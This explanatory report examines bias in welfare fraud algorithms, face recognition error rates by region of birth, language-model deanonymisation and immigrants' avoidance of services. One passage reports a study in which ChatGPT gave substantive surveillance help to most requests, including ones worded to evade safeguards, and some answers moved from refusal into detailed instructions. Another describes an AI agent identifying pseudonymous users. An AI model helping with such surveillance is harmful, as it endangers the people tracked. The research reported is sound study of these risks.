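Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B have made a mistake. In both groups, the system catches half of the people with a mistake, and half of the people it flags have made one. Out of 1,000 people in group A, the system catches 100 of the 200 with a mistake and wrongly flags 100 of the 800 without one, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Out of 1,000 people in group B, it catches 50 of the 100 with a mistake and wrongly flags 50 of the 900 without one, a rate of 5.6%. A person who has made no mistake is therefore more than twice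 as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

The agency could lower group A's false positive rate to 5.6% at the same precision, but it would then catch only 22% of that group's mistakes instead of 50%. Unless its predictions are perfect, no system can have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for two groups that make mistakes at different rates. Some arguments about whether an algorithm is biased are about which of these measures to equalise. Random checks are needed to find out whether the groups' mistake rates do differ, because the identity can't show this.

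### Sweden's model for parents of sick children

Parents in Sweden can claim temporary parental benefit when they miss work to look after a sick child. About 900,000 do so each year, and the Social Insurance Agency usually takes their word for it. From 2013 to 2025 the agency used machine learning to give applicants risk scores, and the highest scores automatically led to an investigation for suspected fraud.

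For three years the agency refused to give even basic facts about its models to journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. The journalists eventually got the data from the agency's inspectorate, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The dataset covers 6,129 parents whom the agency investigated in 2017, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

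The audit was possible because investigators checked the randomly selected parents regardless of their scores, so the results show roughly how often each group makes mistakes and what share of applicants it represents. The journalists scaled these shares up to all 977,730 applicants and compared the result with the model's choices. They found that parents with a foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad, were about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as other parents. Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. However, flags on parents with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to be right.

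These three results have different denominators, so they can all be true even though they look contradictory. The table illustrates this with an invented population whose selection rates are similar in scale to the real ones.

| | Foreign background | Swedish background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 360 | 120 | 3.0 |
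| Flagged, without a mistake | 640 | 280 | 2.3 |
| Precision | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |
| All applicants without a mistake | 75,000 | 80,000 | 0.9 |
| False positive rate | 0.85% | 0.35% | 2.4 |

The model's flags are wrong less often for parents with a foreign background than for other parents, but it flags so many more parents with a foreign background that it also wrongly flags more of them. In 2017 it flagged only about one in 190 applicants, so despite the ratio of 2.4, most blameless parents in either group never heard from an investigator.

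Different mistake rates explain only part of the gap. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to miss a mistake if the parent had a Swedish background. In the invented population, the model catches 1.4% of the mistakes in the foreign-background group, more than twice the 0.6% it catches in the other group. This can happen without any rule against foreigners, because a single cut-off for everybody will catch more of a group's mistakes if more of its parents have very high scores. The journalists couldn't tell whether this was the cause in Sweden, because the agency did not disclose the model's code or the information it used.

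The evidence of bias is clearer for women than for parents with a foreign background, for whom precision conflicts with the other measures. Every measure indicates bias against women. The model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although they made no more mistakes in the random checks, and it was slightly less precise for women.

The agency did not dispute the design of the analysis. It argued that its models find mistakes more accurately than random selection, that banks and insurers also use risk scoring, and that selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the decision. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, also made this last argument, according to the Lighthouse Reports (2024) overview of the investigation. But the agency can delay payments while it investigates, which is a disadvantage to a parent who needs the money for rent, even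 if the investigator later clears them.

The agency had also designed a two-step fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share among flagged parents is at least double, or at most half, its share in the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. The agency looks further only at groups that fail this step. If a quarter of applicants have a foreign background and the model selects them 2.5 times as often as everyone else, they will make up about 45% of flagged parents. The model still passes, because that share is less than double their share of applicants and only about 20 points above it. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the test, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share among flagged parents was no more than half their share in the random sample. No group failed the second step.

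### What the agency's own figures add

A possible defence of the model is that immigrants cheat more. The agency's figures in Försäkringskassan (2024) seem to support this, and unlike the journalists' results, they separate immigrants from native-born children of immigrants. The figures cover people the agency reported to the police for suspected benefit fraud between late 2019 and 2023. They divide each group's share of these suspects by its share of a comparison population, so a value of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

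| Benefit | Foreign-born | Native-born with foreign-born parents | Other native-born | Foreign-born share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of a sick child | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Sickness benefit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 44% |
| Personal assistance | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 63% |
| Child benefit | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 88% |

Poverty doesn't seem to explain all of this. For sickness benefit, the agency found that foreign-born people, especially men, were over-represented whatever their income.

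Many people the agency suspects of fraud are never convicted. The agency says it must explain why it suspects a crime but doesn't have to prove intent before going to the police. The police investigate relatively few of its reports. Lighthouse Reports found that the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving the sick-child benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

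The police reports also depend partly on whom the agency chose to investigate. If it checks one group 2.5 times as often and finds a mistake 1.2 times as often per check, as happened under the model in 2017, it will find three times as many mistakes per applicant in that group. The agency's figures for the same benefit imply that foreign-born parents were about 3.5 times as likely to be suspects as native-born parents whose own parents were also native-born. Most of that gap could reflect the model's pattern of checks. Immigrants may still make more mistakes or cheat more often, but figures on police reports aren't enough to establish whether they do.

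Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025), a later report on the sick-child benefit, says that the share of randomly checked cases with at least one error fell from 25% in 2019 to 16% in 2024. It repeats the figures of 2.1 and 1.9 for suspects but doesn't break the random checks down by birthplace. The errors include innocent ones, so such a breakdown would measure mistakes better than fraud.

Some newspapers drew conclusions that the figures don't support. Brussels Signal's *Sweden* reported that foreigners were 30 times as likely as native-born people to commit child-benefit fraud. That number comes from dividing 3.0 by 0.1, both of which the agency had rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 60. It is also a ratio of police reports, not of fraud committed. The agency's explanation for the gap is that people often receive child benefit wrongly because they have moved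 abroad without saying so, and immigrants are more likely to leave Sweden.

In the sick-child figures, native-born people with foreign-born parents are over-represented almost as much as immigrants, but they make up only 7% of suspects, so immigrants account for most of the gap. The audit's foreign-background category combines the two groups. The inspectorate's dataset was also available broken down by birth abroad, but the journalists' written results use the broader category.

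### Why Sweden stopped using the model

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the model. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, mentions the journalists' article. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The suspension is therefore not an official finding of discrimination.

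In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had suspended the model in order to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. A new law has given it monthly access to these data since January 2025.

An employer's record can show whether a parent was at work on a given day, whereas a risk score only shows how often similar parents made mistakes. If the records are reliable, using them should reduce the number of innocent people investigated in every group. It also means that the agency collects more data about every working parent, immigrant or native-born.

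### Amsterdam's attempt to correct the bias

Amsterdam set out to build software that would choose which welfare applications to investigate, with fewer investigations overall and less bias than its caseworkers showed. The city also gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

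The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant. None was nationality or ethnicity, but the first version still treated citizens and noncitizens differently.

| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of blameless applicants | 43.9% | 25.9% |
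| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |

The pattern is the same as in Sweden. The model flagged noncitizens more often and was more likely to flag a blameless noncitizen than a blameless Dutch citizen, but its flags on noncitizens were more often correct. The rates are far higher than an ordinary applicant would have faced. They imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and officials had decided that more than half of those cases deserved investigation. If those officials had been too suspicious of foreigners, the model would have learned the same bias.

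The city decided to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure over precision because it cared more about the burden on applicants than about efficiency. By this measure, noncitizens were about 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

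To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases in the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that hadn't deserved investigation. With these weights, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the city's test data.

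The correction widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The original model had already been more likely to flag blameless full-time parents than other blameless applicants, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only for nationality, and some of the burden of being wrongly flagged shifted to other groups.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The correction had worked on earlier applicants, so other factors may have contributed to these differences. Lighthouse Reports found the change hard to explain.

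Besides showing bias, the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce. The investigations it prompted were barely more likely than those chosen by caseworkers to find a case that deserved investigation. The cut-off was probably too low. The city could easily have raised it, but shelved the project in November 2023 instead.

Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but they appeared less likely to wrongly investigate noncitizens than people with only Dutch nationality. By the city's chosen measure, the first model would have been worse for noncitizens than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The comparisons involving noncitizens are based on nationality, so they count an immigrant with a Dutch passport as Dutch. The city also had trouble reproducing some of its own results, though the differences didn't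 change the overall findings.

### Models that use nationality or foreign ties

Other agencies have put nationality directly into their models. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many repay ruinous sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. One factor in the authority's risk model was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model helped decide which parents came under suspicion, but some of the harm came from rules that let officials reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

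Denmark's welfare agency has used a model to look for people who draw benefits while living abroad. According to a 2024 investigation by Amnesty International, its inputs include "foreign affiliation", a measure of a person's ties to other countries. This has some logic, since people with ties abroad are more likely to move there, but an immigrant who regularly phones family abroad or owns a flat there may look riskier than a native-born person without such ties. Amnesty's evidence came from documents, which showed what the agency designed the model to look for. Amnesty had no results by group like those from Sweden, so the size of any gap in wrongful flags is unknown.

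The British evidence is even more limited. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that looks for fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it analysed, including nationality. These disparities are unlikely to be due to chance, but statistical significance doesn't show which nationalities the model flagged more often or whether the difference was large enough to matter.

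### Three neutral-looking rules

An agency can leave nationality out of an algorithm and still get much the same result through proxies. The Dutch student-grant checks are a good example because the method was simple. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that paid the grants, gave students a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents received higher scores. Staff used the scores to decide whom to investigate, and some investigations included a visit to the student's home.

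Each rule has a plausible reason. A student whose parents live 300 metres away has less need to rent a room than one whose parents live 200 kilometres away. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) found that vocational students and students living within 10 kilometres of their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, which it defines as the student or at least one parent having been born outside Europe.

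In 2023 the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit compared the scores with figures on students' origins. It found that the rules labelled students with a non-European background as high risk more often than other students. The unequal treatment had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

People also helped choose whom to investigate at DUO, and this didn't prevent the discrimination. That weakens the Swedish agency's argument that a human decision makes the selection harmless.

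In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, which in European law means that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The government set aside €61 million for compensation. More than 350,000 students had received a score over the years, though most never had a visit.

Holstege and colleagues couldn't calculate a reliable false positive rate or precision because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data from 2014 and 2019. They compared selection rates instead, which measure how unequally groups were selected but not whether the students under suspicion were more likely to have cheated.

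### Auditing without records of origin

DUO didn't record where students or their parents were born. Many agencies don't, partly because European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The restriction protects people from officials who would misuse the data, but it also makes discrimination harder to find.

Algorithm Audit got round the problem with help from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has data on where people were born. The office supplied only totals, such as how many vocational students aged 19 or 20 who lived one to two kilometres from their parents had a non-European background. DUO's three characteristics could be combined in 160 ways. Since every student in a combination had the same score, the auditors could compare scores with origins without learning any individual's origin. The office rounded its totals to the nearest ten and withheld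 results for groups of fewer than ten people.

Holstege and colleagues then tested a method that needs no data on origin. Their software starts with all students in one group and splits it in two, looking for students with similar characteristics whom the rules treated differently from the rest. It keeps splitting until further splits would make the groups too small. The researchers set aside a fifth of the students in advance and used them to check that the differences between groups weren't due to chance. The software found three groups for 2014 when students whose risk was unknown were left out.

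| Typical students in the group | Number | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, usually far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the last column afterwards, using the statistics office's totals. The software had identified the most heavily flagged group of students without data on anyone's origin, and that group had by far the largest share of students with non-European backgrounds.

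The method can understate a gap. If origin made no difference within each of these groups, students with a non-European background would have had about a 28% chance of a high-risk label, against 18% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. The true ratio would be higher if students with a non-European background tended to score higher than others in the same group. An auditor who had only the software's groups would also have to guess that origin was the important difference, because the students in the third group were also younger or older than average and mostly on vocational courses, and nothing in the output would have ruled out age or class. Holstege and colleagues therefore recommend the tool as a starting point for human experts, not as a test for discrimination.

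Even agencies that could get data on people's origin seldom check their decisions for ethnic discrimination. Sweden's National Audit Office examined seven agencies in 2026, including the Social Insurance Agency, the police and the tax agency, and found that they rarely did so on their own initiative and relied mostly on complaints. The agencies could identify only two proven cases of such discrimination between 2015 and 2025, according to the audit report annexed to the Swedish government's response, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026).

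Complaints are a poor way to find a biased risk score. A parent under investigation usually doesn't know that an algorithm picked her, and she can't see that it picked parents with her background more than twice as often as other parents. The agencies told the auditors they were unsure which personal data they could lawfully use to look for discrimination. In August 2026 the government instructed Sweden's equality ombudsman to help the agencies, with particular attention to AI, and to report back by March 2028.

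## Laboratory tests of face recognition and language models

Face recognition software is easier to audit than a welfare system, where an audit depends on what the agency chose to record. A tester who knows who is in each photograph can run the software and count its mistakes. Nobody outside ICE can do this for its street scans, because the agency doesn't publish how many matches were wrong. Laboratory tests are therefore the best evidence on how often the software confuses two people, and whether it does so more often for people from some parts of the world.

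### Verification, search and the threshold

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. One-to-one verification compares a single pair, such as a traveller's face and her passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one photograph with a collection, called a gallery.

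The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software accepts as a match. The main source of these rates is NIST, the US government's standards institute, which tests algorithms that companies submit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that raising the similarity score required for a match, called the threshold, reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true matches. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, so if the software tends to give higher scores to two strangers from Ghana than to two strangers from Poland, it will produce more false matches for Ghanaians.

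In a search, each extra photograph is another chance of a mistake. If the comparisons are independent, then

**FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N**

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns at least one wrong person. FPIR roughly equals N × FMR when that product is far below 1, where N is the number of photographs in the gallery and FMR is the false match rate.

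Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. At a departure gate, where the gallery holds perhaps 300 passengers, a stranger has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of matching one of them. The databases behind Mobile Fortify hold more than 1.2 billion images. A search of all of them would return about 1,200 false candidates on average.

This example is illustrative, because neither the app's threshold nor the part of the database it searches is public. Engineers normally raise the threshold for a bigger gallery, and NIST notes that some search algorithms keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Testers also usually measure false match rates on pairs of people of the same sex and similar age and origin, while most people in a huge gallery look much less like the person being searched for. So 1,200 may well be too high, but a vendor's "one in a million" is still hard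 to interpret without knowing the size of the gallery.

False candidates matter most when the right person isn't in the gallery. Emre applied for a visa, so his photograph is almost certainly on file and should normally get the highest score. The gallery may have no photograph of an immigrant who crossed the border without meeting an official, or of a native-born citizen who has never had a passport, in which case any match would be wrong.

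### NIST's tests by region of birth

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), its first large study of this kind, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered people born in 24 countries and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates at which algorithms missed true matches often differed by a factor of less than 3. Even then, the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

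The current search test uses a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. Testers search it with 858,098 better photographs, taken at application offices with a dedicated camera. Only some of the people in these photographs are also in the gallery. For each algorithm, the testers set the match threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery wrongly returns someone. They then count the errors for everyone else at the same threshold.

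The results differ widely between algorithms. In one NIST example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so around two in five searches returned the wrong person.

The make-up of the gallery explains part of that gap. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce an error. If errors rise in proportion to the number of similar people in the gallery, the gap with equal numbers would be about 60 times. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women. In one NIST example, their error rate was 19 times that of Eastern European women, but the gallery has only 10,675 West African women. With equal numbers, the gap would have been about 50 times.

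One-to-one tests avoid this complication because they have no gallery. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented results for men aged 20 to 35 from an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The threshold was meant to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000.

| Where both men were born | False match rate | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
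| India | 1 in 3,700 | 6 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 9 times |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 15 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times |

Sex and age matter too. For two Nigerian women over 65, the same algorithm's rate was about 1 in 72.

The software mostly confuses people of similar origin. Its false match rate was about 1 in 5,000 for a Mexican man and a Salvadoran man, and about 1 in 400,000 for a Mexican and a Pole. A database of Mexican visa photographs therefore poses a much greater risk of false matches to people of Mexican descent, including those whose families have lived in Texas for five generations, than to anyone else.

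No NIST test directly measures whether immigrants face more false matches than the native-born. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which it doesn't have on file, so it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents and left out places like the United States, Britain and France. A woman born in Los Angeles to Korean parents presumably faces much the same error rate as a woman who moved there from Seoul, and a Polish immigrant probably faces a lower one than either. Immigrants to the United States come largely from Latin America and Asia, so as a group they probably do face more false matches than native-born Americans.

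### Can developers close the gap?

Differences between faces don't make the gap inevitable. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matter a lot. NIST says some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, though the leading algorithms' error rates still generally vary between groups.

Accuracy also continues to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version in NIST's test of visa and border photographs. It also described the algorithm as "top tier" for fairness in false positives. The company is reporting its own results, but NIST's earlier example of a threefold gap makes it plausible that a good algorithm can come close to equal treatment.

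An agency can also reduce the harm without changing its software by setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives, as NIST recommends. But the system will then miss more true matches in every group, which an enforcement agency may not want to accept.

These tests don't establish how well Mobile Fortify works. NIST has tested algorithms from NEC, which supplies the app's matching technology, but companies submit prototypes for testing, and the version on officers' phones may be different.

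### Missed matches

A missed match helps someone hiding from the police, but it can cause problems for a traveller at an airport. If the camera at the departure gate fails to recognise Joan, airline staff check her documents and she boards. They do the same for Emre, but NIST points out that a visa holder's exit may then go unrecorded. He could later appear to have overstayed, just as he could if the airline misspelled his name.

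Poor photography causes many of these errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, bad lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person will photograph the face at an angle. Better lighting and adjustable cameras would help.

Children are harder to recognise because their faces change. Grother reports a test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, an American face-search company, on people first photographed in their early teens. When testers searched with a photograph taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Some other algorithms did much better. DHS wants to keep children's photographs partly to recognise the same people as adults, and these results make that justification weaker for some algorithms than for others.

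### Why street photographs do worse

Passport photographers control the light, the distance and the angle of the head, but an officer photographing someone in a car park has very little control over these, and the person may be moving or looking away.

Modern software handles such pictures well if the gallery includes a photograph of the right person. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The algorithms found it even when he searched with a full-profile picture taken ten years later.

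The greater danger is a false match. Grother shows that comparing a tiny face image, 32 by 24 pixels, with a larger one can produce a high similarity score for two different people. An image that small has lost most of the details that distinguish people. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A phone held a metre from someone's face should avoid the worst of these problems, but a distant security camera may not.

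Critics have faulted NIST for testing on photographs that are too good. NIST accepts that its pictures don't cover every real-world defect, but replies that large differences in false matches appear even with good ones. Bad photographs can widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm, and researchers haven't fully worked out when each happens.

### Language models and ordinary writing

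Face recognition needs a photograph on file, but a language model can look for clues to someone's identity in text they wrote anonymously. For example, a commenter who mentions cramming for "board exams" at 17 probably went to school in South Asia.

In 2023, language models could already infer personal details from people's writing fairly well. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked it for personal details about the writers, including where they lived and where they were born. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time overall. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could identify the native language of 91.7% of the writers of a set of English test essays. Since then, chatbot users have also had models use details such as road markings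 and plants to work out where holiday photos were taken, although many of the best-known examples are demonstrations, not controlled tests.

The essays in the test came from an exam for people whose first language isn't English, so the test didn't measure how often a model would mistake a native English speaker for a foreigner. Language is also a poor guide to legal status, since many native-born Americans grew up speaking Spanish at home and many immigrants grew up speaking English.

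Current models can also identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and asked it to identify users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, from their pseudonymous profiles and comments. The agent also tried to identify participants in interviews for the AI company Anthropic. It named people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

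Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching anonymous accounts across two sets. A model first picks out details that might reveal who someone is, such as a job or a home town. The method then searches the other set for accounts with a similar meaning, even if the wording is different. Finally, a model compares the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit. In one test, they split a single person's Reddit history into an earlier and a later part, treated the parts as two people, and checked whether the method could link them.

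That test resembles a problem an immigration agency might want to solve. Emre had to list his social media accounts when he applied for his visa, so the government has writing it knows is his. It could in principle use that writing to look for an anonymous account he didn't list. It has no such list for Joan. No public record shows that an agency does this, but the search no longer requires a large team of analysts.

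It is unknown whether the method works better on immigrants than on the native-born. Mentioning a childhood in Izmir and a job in Leeds narrows the search to far fewer people than mentioning only the job, which should make immigrants easier to identify. But programmers who write a lot in English are unusually easy to identify, and results from them may not apply to a farm worker who posts occasionally in Mixtec.

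### Do chatbots refuse to help?

Companies that offer chatbots to the public train them to refuse some harmful requests. Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested how ChatGPT responded to requests for help with surveillance (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, 2026). Hussain reviewed every answer by hand.

| Type of request | Requests | Substantive help given | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 55 | 33 | 60% |
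| Worded to get round the safeguards | 55 | 40 | 73% |

Some answers that began with a refusal went on to give detailed instructions. The two sets covered different tasks, so the difference between 60% and 73% doesn't measure how much the clever wording helped. The rates also don't apply to surveillance requests in general, because Hussain chose the requests to explore what the chatbot might produce. Some of the requests could have been ordinary technical jobs.

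The study wasn't about immigrants, and refusals would probably do little to restrain an immigration agency, which can buy specialised software or run its own model. They matter more when the user is a private individual. An employer who wants to threaten a worker with deportation, or an abusive husband looking for a wife whose visa depends on him, doesn't have Palantir's products but can use a chatbot.

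### After the match

A laboratory test ends when the software returns a score, but in practice an officer then has to decide what to do with it. Many police systems have no similarity threshold and always return a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person isn't in the gallery, all of those candidates are wrong, and only a human can reject them. Grother also describes how Clearview's users can lower the threshold to get leads when a search finds nothing.

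Human review is a limited safeguard. Grother notes that software is now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group. All four conditions may apply to an officer on the street. People still have some advantages, such as being able to spot a scar that appears in only one of the pictures and to consider other evidence.

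Police can also ignore evidence that a match is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. No accuracy test could have predicted that police would hold her despite the video. In Woodburn, officers also made an arrest after the face recognition app had matched the same woman to two different people.

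Laboratory tests also cannot show whom officers will choose to scan. If officers scan immigrants more often, an immigrant is more likely than a native-born neighbour to be wrongly matched, even by an app that is equally accurate for everyone. In the same way, Emre's ten checks a year put him at greater risk of a false flag than Joan's one.

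## Surveys, interviews and natural experiments on avoiding services

Monitoring can harm even people whom no system has flagged, if they avoid a clinic or turn down a benefit because they fear what will happen to their data. Audits and laboratory tests of a system's errors don't measure this harm. These chilling effects are hard to measure because someone who stays away leaves no record, and people also stop claiming benefits for reasons other than fear, such as finding a better job. Researchers therefore have to estimate what people would have done if they hadn't been afraid.

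### Comparing two changes

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, a government announces that it will share health insurance records with immigration officers, and enrolment changes over the next year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant families | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| Native-born families | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −6 points |

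The 2-point fall among native-born families is an estimate of the fall that immigrant families would have had without the announcement. Subtracting it from the 8-point fall among immigrant families leaves 6 points as the estimated effect of the announcement. A study of immigrant families alone would have produced an estimate of 8 points.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the announcement. If restaurants that employ many immigrants raised their pay that year, some immigrant families may have earned too much to qualify, and researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting drop in enrollment to fear. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the announcement, but they can at least check whether the groups followed the same trend before it.

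The 6-point estimate also requires that the announcement had no effect on the native-born comparison group. Some native-born people have immigrant parents or spouses and may be frightened too. If fear caused one point of the fall among the native-born, the true effect on immigrant families was 7 points.

### Secure Communities

In 2008 ICE began Secure Communities, a programme that checks the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. Police already sent these fingerprints to the FBI to look for a criminal record. The FBI now automatically forwarded them to DHS, which searched IDENT, the database that today also stores noncitizens' border photographs. This required a link between two databases but no AI. If ICE found grounds for deportation, it could ask the police to hold the person for up to 48 hours. Before the programme, immigration officers had to interview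 prisoners, and they reached fewer than 15% of local jails.

Many counties lacked digital fingerprint scanners, so the programme took from October 2008 to January 2013 to reach the whole country. Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, treated this delay as a natural experiment, an event that affects some people before others for reasons outside the researchers' control. They compared benefit claims before and after the programme arrived, between counties it had reached and those it had not, and between Hispanic households and non-Hispanic Black and white households. Hispanic people were the subject of 93% of ICE's requests to hold someone, so the programme should have frightened them most.

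With three comparisons, a recession that hit everyone in a county would not distort the result, but a shock that hit only Hispanic households just as the programme reached their county would. ICE also tended to start the programme earlier in some counties than others, depending partly on their Hispanic population and distance from Mexico. But Alsan and Yang found no sharp change in claims before the programme arrived, which makes a hidden cause less likely.

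They studied households headed by citizens, who can't be deported, and focused on those whose head had not finished high school. After the programme arrived, the share of Hispanic households receiving food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points from 21%, or by about a tenth, as households dropped out or never joined. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or about 30%.

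Citizens may have been afraid because the food stamp application form routinely asks for the name, citizenship status and Social Security number of everyone in the household, including people who aren't applying. Almost all states promised not to pass these details to ICE, but a citizen could think the promise was probably sincere and still not want to risk a relative's deportation.

Several other results suggest that fear reduced claims. Claims fell most where many Hispanic families were mixed-status, and hardly at all in "sanctuary cities", where local authorities did not routinely hold people for ICE. The fall was also smaller where many Hispanic residents were Puerto Rican or Cuban and so faced little or no risk of deportation. Households that had claimed before, and so knew how to apply, also dropped out. This is evidence against another explanation Alsan and Yang considered, that people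 had heard less about the benefits because fewer of their friends were claiming.

The study counted as "citizens" both people born in the United States and naturalised citizens who had lived there for more than a decade, so it gives no separate figure for the native-born. But it suggests that some native-born Americans gave up food and money to protect relatives. Joan would probably keep claiming benefits unless she married Emre.

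The study is weaker evidence about data sharing in particular, because Secure Communities used police fingerprints, not benefit records, and led to many more deportations as well as more data checks. The study shows that people may avoid a service even when it shares no data with ICE, but not how much more they would avoid one that does.

A study summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same gradual roll-out and found that Secure Communities increased the rate at which Hispanic people became victims of crime by 16%, with no overall change for non-Hispanic people. Criminals may have guessed that Hispanic victims would avoid the police, though the rise in crime doesn't prove this.

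### Noncitizen parents and citizen children

The citizens in Alsan and Yang's study were protecting other people, whereas a noncitizen mother who enrols her child in Medicaid may also be putting herself at risk. In *Inside the Refrigerator*, Watson (2014) found that stronger federal immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid participation among noncitizens' children, even when the children were citizens.

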